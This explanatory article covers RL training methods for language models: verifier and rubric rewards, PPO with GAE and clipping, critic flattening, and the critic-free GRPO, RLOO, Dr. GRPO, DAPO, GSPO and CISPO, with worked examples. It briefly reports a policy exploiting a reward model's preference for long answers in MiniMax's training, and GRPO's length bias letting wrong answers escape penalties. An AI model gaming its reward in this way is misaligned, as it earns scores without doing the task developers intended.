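Once the reference answers or tests exist, each further check takes only computing time. Most of the effort goes into obtaining them, and for many tasks they don't exist. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the need for a verifiable ground truth as the central limitation of RLVR.

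Checkers also make mistakes. *TinyV* (2025) reports that training improves when checkers produce fewer false negatives, which are correct answers they reject. Suppose the stored solution is "1/2" and a crude checker rejects "0.5". If four rollouts are all correct but one uses the decimal, their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.75 and training makes a correct solution less likely.

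The opposite error is a false positive, in which a check of the final result gives full reward to a flawed solution. Faulty reasoning can reach the right number by luck, and a program with a bug can pass every test written for it.

### Rubrics and reasoning judges

A rubric breaks a vague judgement into specific criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own criteria with their own weights. In a simple version, where the weights add up to 1, the reward is

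$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. For the student's email to the professor, the criteria might be an apology (weight 0.3), a reason (0.2), a new date (0.3) and a polite tone (0.2). A polite apology with a reason but no date would score 0.7. The curt answer, which offers only an excuse, would score 0.2. With a single criterion that checks for the correct answer, the formula reduces to RLVR.

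A program can check some criteria, but judging tone and relevance usually requires a language model. Lambert describes rubric rewards as a later use of the model judges that developers first used as cheap labellers. A rubric narrows the judge's task, since it is easier to tell whether an email proposes a date than how good the email is. The judge's biases remain, and the rubric adds a new source of error because qualities it doesn't list add nothing to the reward.

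Rubrics can come from web pages or subject experts. QuRL, a method described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), extracts them from web pages for each question and uses them as rewards for GRPO. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) also uses GRPO but relies on subject experts for its rubrics. Rubrics can be used in offline training too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* mentions their use in building preference datasets for models that handle images.

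Rubrics are useful even when a problem has a correct answer. The survey cites work that uses them to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that would pass a check of the final answer. It also reports a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

Another way to improve a judge is to have it reason before it decides, and the early evidence for this is favourable but uneven. Bai and colleagues found that written reasoning made larger models clearly more accurate on 438 test comparisons. It also made them overconfident, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1, and they got better policies by limiting the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%. Lee and colleagues found that, with plain instructions, reasoning raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Averaging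 over 16 randomly sampled explanations lowered agreement from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%. Both studies prompted ordinary models to explain themselves, so their results may not carry over to newer judges trained specifically to reason.

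## How does PPO train a model on reward scores?

A reward model or verifier gives a finished response a score, which training must use to update the policy's weights. Training can't calculate how the score changes with each weight, as supervised training does with its loss, because the score is for a finished text and the weights only determine how likely the policy was to write it. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO therefore adjust that likelihood.

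### From a score to a gradient

Let θ stand for all of the policy's weights. For a given prompt, the average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

where the sum runs over every possible response. The gradient of $J$, written $\nabla J$, lists how fast $J$ rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in that direction. The rewards don't depend on θ, so

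$$\nabla J=\sum_{y} r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because $\nabla\pi_\theta$ isn't a probability distribution that anyone could draw from. The way out is the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, which allows $\nabla\pi$ to be replaced by $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

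The gradient is now an average over responses the policy generates, so a few rollouts are enough to estimate it. Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992, and it remains the simplest policy-gradient method. In *Lecture 3*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that the factor $\nabla\log\pi$ shows which weight changes would make the sampled tokens more likely, and the reward sets how strongly to make those changes.

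If some rewards arrive before the end of the response, each token can be credited with only the rewards from its own position onward. A token can't affect earlier rewards, so leaving them out removes noise from the gradient estimate without changing its average.

### Subtracting a baseline

REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average, but a single estimate can be badly off. In the email example, the polite answer scores 1.5 and the curt one scores 0.5. Suppose a toy policy with one weight writes each answer half the time, and raising the weight makes the polite answer more likely. In the simplest such policy, $\nabla\log\pi$ is +0.5 for the polite answer and −0.5 for the curt one. A polite rollout then gives an estimate of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a curt rollout gives 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient. But a curt rollout alone moves the weight the wrong way, because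 REINFORCE makes every response with a positive score more likely.

Subtracting the average score, 1.0, as a baseline fixes this. The polite rollout gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the curt one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so either rollout alone yields the true gradient. In a real model, some noise remains because a single baseline can't account for millions of possible responses.

The average stays the same for any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled response:

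$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_{y}\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of some responses lowers the probability of others by the same total amount. Giving every response the same reward therefore has no effect on average.

A bad baseline can add a lot of noise. With a baseline of 100, the toy policy's two estimates would still average 0.25, but they would be −49.25 and 49.75. Subtracting the expected reward instead gives much lower variance, close to the lowest possible according to Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They also prove that the baseline for an action can depend on everything sampled before that action. A language model can therefore have a separate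 baseline at every token, which a critic provides.

Noise is a bigger problem in long responses, where one reward multiplies the gradients of thousands of tokens. For rewards between 0 and 1, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* gives an upper bound on the variance of REINFORCE that grows in proportion to the number of actions.

### Sampling and scoring

PPO adds a critic to this recipe and limits how far each batch of rollouts can move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues later used it to train InstructGPT on 256,000 rollouts, in 500 iterations of 512 each.

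In each iteration, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each answer. Developers usually cap the length of answers to save computing time. The cap can cut an answer off mid-sentence, and a reward model can give such text unpredictable scores. Lambert recommends scoring only answers that end properly and giving the others a fixed penalty.

Next comes the KL penalty, which PPO usually charges token by token. The reward for token $t$ is

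$$r_t=-\beta\big[\log\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the charge is 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference model does earns a small bonus instead. Over a whole response the charges add up to β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, whose average is the KL divergence. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), implementations compute these rewards once, at rollout time, and hold them fixed during the updates.

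The best penalty coefficient β depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 helped with a 70-billion-parameter reward model but not with smaller ones. This may be because a better reward model has fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

### Estimating advantages

The critic now reads each response. Let $V_t$ be its prediction, before token $t$, of the reward still to come. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, combines these predictions with the rewards. It starts from the temporal-difference residual, the amount by which a single step turned out better than the critic predicted:

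$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here γ is the discount factor, normally 1 for language models, and the prediction after the last token is 0. The advantage is a weighted sum of this residual and all later ones:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later residuals. Suppose a response has three tokens, the critic's predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the final reward is 1, and there is no discounting or KL penalty. The residuals are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

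| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the critic's prediction from just before the token to just after it, and the actual reward is used only in the last token's advantage.

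Bootstrapping means using the critic's predictions in place of future rewards. It reduces variance because the first token no longer gets credit or blame for everything that happened after it, but the critic's errors now bias the gradient. Suppose the 0.6 in the example is wrong and the true expected reward at that point is 0.9. At λ = 0, the second token gets an advantage of +0.2 when it should get −0.1, so training reinforces a token that made success less likely. At λ = 1, the same error also changes the second token's advantage, but only by shifting its baseline, which cancels out over many rollouts.

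Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because larger batches reduce noise, while bias can lead training to a poor result however much data there is. In their robot experiments, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 did badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting point, and Lambert gives the same figure as a typical default for language models.

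For long responses, λ = 0.95 means much heavier bootstrapping than the number suggests. The last residual's weight in the first token's estimate is λ raised to the number of tokens between them. That is about 0.6% for a response of 100 tokens and almost zero for one of 1,000, so the outcome affects the early tokens' estimates only through the critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* uses a remedy from VAPO, an earlier method, which moves λ closer to 1 as responses get longer. One of its settings gives λ = 0.998 at 1,000 tokens, which raises the outcome's weight in the first token's estimate to about 14%.

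### The clipped update

With the advantages computed, PPO updates the policy in several small steps on the same batch. InstructGPT split each batch of 512 rollouts into eight minibatches of 64. After the first minibatch, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts, and the basic policy-gradient formula doesn't strictly apply. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the policy generated the batch:

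$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

It then maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The product $\rho_t\hat A_t$ rises when a token with a positive advantage becomes more likely or one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. At the start of the update, every ratio is 1, and the gradient of this product is the ordinary policy gradient. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so its range was 0.8 to 1.2. The objective then uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products.

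Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the policy generated it and has an advantage of +0.4. Raising its probability to 0.60 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the product of ratio and advantage to 0.48. Any further increase leaves the objective at 0.48, so the gradient for this token is zero. If the advantage is −0.4, lowering the probability to 0.40 brings the ratio to 0.8 and the product to −0.32, and lowering it further does not improve the objective.

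Updates for other tokens change the same weights, so a token's probability can also move the wrong way. If the ratio for the token with an advantage of +0.4 has fallen to 0.7, its unclipped product is 0.28 and its clipped product is 0.32. The clipped product has no gradient here, so on its own it would leave the drop uncorrected. PPO uses the smaller product, 0.28, which does have a gradient, so the update pushes the probability back up.

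| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises probability | Raises probability | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers probability | Lowers probability |

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping in 2017 on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Penalising divergence from the previous policy instead averaged 0.74 at its best setting, and using neither method averaged −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task. Those policies were tiny networks trained many times on each batch. InstructGPT's training went through each batch only once, which gives the policy less opportunity to change between rollouts, so clipping may matter less there than the robot results suggest.

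The KL penalty is still needed with clipping, because clipping compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch, and that version changes with every iteration. If each of ten iterations raises a token's probability by 20%, the probability ends up about six times as high. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the same frozen reference model, so it limits the total drift.

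The critic learns from the same batch. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction at each token and a target, which is either the reward that followed or, with bootstrapping, a mixture of that reward and the critic's earlier predictions. PPO must compute the advantages with the critic as it was before this update. If the critic had already fitted the batch perfectly, every residual would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

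Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also mixed next-token training on pretraining text into the PPO updates because early runs had made the model worse at public language benchmarks.

### The four models

Classic PPO-based RLHF keeps four models in use throughout training.

| Model | Job | Does PPO update it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses, and is the model that developers keep | Yes |
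| Critic | Predicts the remaining reward before each token | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |

PPO uses the old policy in the ratio $\rho_t$ only for the probabilities that policy gave to the sampled tokens. The training program can save these probabilities, so it needn't keep the old policy as a fifth model.

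The four models don't have to be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a critic with 6 billion parameters each, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for the critic, and they would have required much more computation.

### Why critics go flat

The critic has the hardest learning problem of the four. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of mathematics, makes an error at token 900 and gets a reward of 0. Without bootstrapping or a KL penalty, the critic's target is 0 at every token, including the 899 before the error. The critic can learn that the solution was going well until then only from other rollouts that began similarly and succeeded. But long solutions rarely share more than their first few words, and the policy keeps changing during training.

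Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested how well critics handle this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then took 64 responses, cut each off at 19 different points, and had the policy finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The share of correct answers from each point is a good estimate of what the critic should have predicted there.

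These success rates often jumped or dropped sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. During training, the critic got better at telling correct from incorrect responses, but its predictions varied less and less within each response.

A flat critic is still a valid baseline at λ = 1 because it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But it gives nearly every token in a response the same advantage, which a group average can do without a critic. The result is worse at low λ, where the advantages are changes in the critic's prediction, so a flat critic gives almost every token except the last an advantage near zero.

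Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is in the loss itself. When all $T$ tokens of a response have the same target $R$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(V_t-R)^2=(\bar V-R)^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(V_t-\bar V)^2$$

where $\bar V$ is the average prediction. The second part penalises any variation within the response. With the predictions 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and a reward of 1, the loss is 0.150, whereas a critic that predicted their average of 0.633 at every token would have a loss of only 0.134. This can't be the whole explanation, because over enough rollouts the squared error is still smallest when the critic predicts the true values. It matters because a real critic sees few rollouts from any one point. The second explanation is that neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their preceding text, so they push the critic's weights in nearly the same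 direction and their predictions tend to move together.

The proposed remedy trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth point near the end of very long ones. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, so using fewer points was not enough. This favours the explanation based on neighbouring tokens, because random points also reduce the number of predictions that the variance penalty covers. The gain was much smaller for the larger model, so it is unclear how much the remedy would help at the scale of leading models.

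Another approach, VinePPO, estimates values during training as Li and colleagues did for their test, by generating extra continuations from intermediate points. This avoids the flat critic, but the extra continuations require much more compute as responses get longer.

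## How does GRPO work without a critic?

A critic that predicts nearly the same reward at every token mostly estimates the policy's average reward on a prompt. GRPO, RLOO and several related methods instead estimate this by averaging the rewards of several responses to the prompt, so they don't need to train a second network.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward model also normally scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Dropping the critic requires more sampling, and DeepSeek generated 64 answers to every question.

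### Advantages from a group

Suppose the policy writes $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Kool and colleagues proposed this estimator, RLOO, in 2019. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, treating the whole response as one action and subtracting the KL penalty from its reward before making the comparison. In the paper's tests on summaries and chat with Llama and Pythia models, RLOO beat PPO on every dataset.

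GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and leaves out the division:

$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{Dr.\,GRPO}}=R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

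If only one of four answers to a math problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0.33 = −0.33 |
| GRPO | 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The three methods agree on which answers to reinforce and differ only in scale. For RLOO and Dr. GRPO, the difference is the same for every prompt. The other responses' rewards add up to the group total minus $R_i$, so with $\bar R$ for the group average:

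$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{G\bar R-R_i}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-\bar R)=\frac{G}{G-1}\,\hat A_i^{\mathrm{Dr.\,GRPO}}$$

With four responses the factor is 4/3, which turns 0.75 into 1 and −0.25 into −0.33. With 64 it is only 1.016. A baseline must not depend on the response it is used to judge, but the group average does, because it includes that response's reward. The identity shows that this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up for.

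Two other critic-free methods do not need a group of responses for each prompt. ReMax uses the reward of a single extra response as its baseline, and REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over the whole batch of prompts.

### Groups with equal rewards

If all four answers are correct, the average is 1 and every advantage is 0. The same happens if all four are wrong. Such a group costs as much to generate as any other and contributes nothing to the policy gradient. (GRPO would have to divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation.)

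Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, all the answers fail in 85% of groups of 16. A critic would avoid some of this waste. With a 90% success rate, a correct answer would still get an advantage of about +0.1, regardless of the other answers.

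Developers can also choose problems of suitable difficulty in advance. For *MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax had a strong model try each mathematics problem ten times and kept only those with a pass rate above 0 and below 0.9.

### The full GRPO update

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update, with the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time. For token $t$ of response $i$, it computes

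$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}$$

where $k_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty. It averages these terms within each response, which has $T_i$ tokens:

$$L_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

Training then maximises the average of $L_i$ over the group. Every token in a response has the same advantage $\hat A_i$.

The KL penalty is now a separate term in the objective, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. This way it doesn't disturb the comparison within the group. DeepSeek estimates it at each token as

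$$k=u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, then $u$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 0.19. If the probabilities are swapped, $u$ is 2 and $k$ is 0.31. The estimate is never negative, whereas PPO's log-ratio is negative in the second case and would turn the penalty into a bonus.

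DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 144,000 questions, with β = 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping never took effect. The gains therefore came from the group baseline and the rewards.

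### GRPO still needs a reward

GRPO needs a reward model unless a verifier supplies the rewards, although people sometimes describe it as needing none. The original GRPO experiments used a learned reward model, even though a program could have checked many of the answers. DeepSeek trained this reward model from its own 7-billion-parameter base model, and the published algorithm lists the reward model as an input. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version that keeps training the reward model on the policy's new answers mixed with 10% of older data, because a reward model can become outdated as the policy changes.

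MiniMax used both kinds of reward. Programs checked mathematics, logic puzzles and code, while a reward model handled about 25,000 general tasks. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the reward model compared each response with a reference answer and gave it −1, 0 or 1. Dropping the critic does not prevent over-optimisation, and this reward model preferred long answers whatever the quality of their reasoning. Fixes made before training often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this preference, so MiniMax monitored response length during training and recalibrated the reward model when length rose without better results.

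### Known biases

Dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, the standard deviation is 0.24, so GRPO multiplies the differences from the average by about 4.1. With eight correct answers, it multiplies them by 2. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias. Questions that the policy nearly always solves get the same extra weight as the hardest questions, where it might be useful.

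Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise in a reward model's scores. If four responses score 1.49, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.51, GRPO gives the lowest an advantage of −1.41 and the highest +1.41, although the scores are almost equal. Dr. GRPO would give those two responses −0.01 and +0.01.

GRPO's division by response length, the factor $1/T_i$, creates a different problem. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, GRPO penalises each of its tokens by 0.0058 when it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.00058 when it has 1,000. The policy can therefore reduce this penalty by making wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

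DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason at length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes part of the growth to GRPO's length bias. The paper tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Responses grew longer while the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, so some of the growth was real learning, at least in this small model. After the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy.

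Dr. GRPO removes the bias by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length. All five open-source PPO implementations that the researchers examined had the same problem because they also divided by response length, and some did so before GRPO existed.

Dr. GRPO doesn't address the third weakness, the shared advantage, which penalises the correct parts of a failed solution as much as the error. DeepSeek tried a variant with a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This restores some of the detail a critic is meant to provide, but it requires a network that can judge unfinished solutions.

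### DAPO

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University found that plain GRPO brought the base model Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes, added one at a time, that raised the team's score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
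|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise responses close to the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token the same weight | 42% |
| Replace groups with equal rewards | 50% |

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to keep the policy's answers varied. With the limit at 1.2 (ε = 0.2), a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Rare tokens therefore have trouble becoming common, and in early runs the answers within a group became nearly identical. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

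The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens would have its reward cut from 1 to 0.5. DAPO also gives every token the same weight by dividing by the total number of tokens instead of by each response's own length. This counters the same bias that Dr. GRPO addresses, but DAPO still divides by the standard deviation.

The largest gain, 8 points, came from replacing groups whose answers all received the same reward. DAPO keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. This takes more rollouts per step, so comparing methods by step count somewhat overstates DAPO's efficiency. The team reports that training still reached the same score in less time, because the longest responses take up most of the generation time.

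The individual gains are less certain than the total. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, more than some of the changes contributed. The team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't make up for the small number of problems. Each change's share of the 20 points could also have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

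### GSPO

GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token, although the reward belongs to the whole response. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), uses one ratio per response:

$$s_i=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the geometric mean is 1.01, while the whole response has become about 21,000 times more likely, a ratio too large to be a useful weight. GSPO clips the geometric mean, so it keeps or drops whole responses.

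GSPO's developers wanted a method that could train mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Lambert notes that such models are prone to numerical problems and that unstable token ratios add a lot of noise to the gradient. According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, the method is more stable and efficient than GRPO, needs no special measures for mixture-of-experts models, and helped improve the Qwen3 models.

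GSPO's benefit may come mostly from clipping whole responses rather than from weighting them by its ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares two versions of the method on mathematics, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. One version used GSPO's ratio both to weight responses and to decide which ones to clip, and the other used it only for clipping. Their learning curves mostly overlapped.

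*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that GSPO's shared ratio obscures the contribution of individual tokens and that GSPO often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticises GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. The complaint about individual tokens seems overstated as a comparison with GRPO, because GRPO's token ratios measure how far the policy has moved since sampling, not which tokens helped to solve the problem.

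### CISPO

MiniMax had a different problem with clipping. Its base model rarely produced words such as "However" and "Wait", which a model uses when it starts to question its own reasoning. When such a word appeared in a successful response, the first update often raised its probability beyond the clipping limit. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, so clipping then excluded the word from the remaining 15. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, didn't help enough.

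Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits the weight of such a token and keeps its gradient. Each token contributes

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\;\hat A_i\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Suppose a token in a correct answer has gone from a probability of 0.01 to 0.03, a ratio of 3. GRPO would give it no gradient, while CISPO with a limit of, say, 2 would give it a weight of 2. The limit biases the gradient slightly but reduces noise, a trade-off that Lambert compares with PPO's practice of dropping the gradient.

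In MiniMax's comparison, which also used Qwen2.5-32B and AIME 2024, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half the training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company still used an adapted version of CISPO. As with DAPO and GSPO, the main evidence for the method comes from its developers, who had an incentive to tune it carefully.

### Why one reward per response can be enough

Giving every token credit for the whole reward looks crude, but He and colleagues prove that it can yield the right gradient on average. They assume that a response's score is the sum of the rewards that its tokens deserve, even if nobody knows those token rewards. Without discounting, the score can then be split at any token $t$:

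$$R=\sum_{k<t}r_k+\sum_{k\ge t}r_k$$

As in REINFORCE, rewards from before token $t$ add nothing on average to that token's gradient, so token $t$ gets credit only for rewards from $t$ onward.

The assumption rules out scores that miss part of what matters. If a verifier passes a flawed solution, no amount of averaging will reveal the mistake. He and colleagues also apply their conclusion to GRPO, but GRPO divides by standard deviation and length, which changes the average gradient, so the theorem fits RLOO and Dr. GRPO better.

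An estimate that is right on average can still be very noisy. He et al. suspect that PPO could do better than GRPO and RLOO on a wide range of tasks, because its critic provides a more accurate baseline at each token. Their method, TRePO, estimates such baselines by sampling extra responses.

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that noise is a minor problem in RLHF. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its updates vary much less than those of a robot that starts from random behaviour. They tested this by training Llama-7B with PPO at four values of λ. The reward was highest at λ = 1, which relies least on the critic's predictions, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. The experiments used chat responses scored by a reward model, so they provide little evidence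 about tasks with hundreds of steps.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) offers another explanation for why critic-free methods work. Training computes gradients by working backwards through the network. In a transformer, later positions read from earlier ones through attention, so the gradient from a late token also reaches the internal states at earlier tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that this backward signal approximates the value gradient, which is how much the expected reward would change if an internal state changed slightly. If so, critic-free methods use information about values without a network that predicts them.

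Their proof is for an idealised model whose outputs are continuous and vary by added noise. A real language model picks separate tokens, and the backward signal can't pass through that choice. They bound the resulting error at each step by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{H}{\log|V|}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the token choice (zero if the policy is certain), $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $C$ is a constant. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the bound is 0.09$C$ for a fairly predictable token with an entropy of 0.1, and 0.24$C$ for an even choice between two tokens. Most tokens are predictable, so the typical error may be small. But it is likely to be largest where the solution could go either way, and those are the tokens for which credit matters most. The argument also relies on the KL penalty to keep the policy predictable, and Dr. GRPO, DAPO and CISPO all drop that penalty.

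The main objection to relying on one reward per response concerns long tasks. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that classical theory predicts critic-free methods should fail when rewards come long after the decisions that earned them. In their analysis, the errors add up over all remaining steps and can grow with distance.

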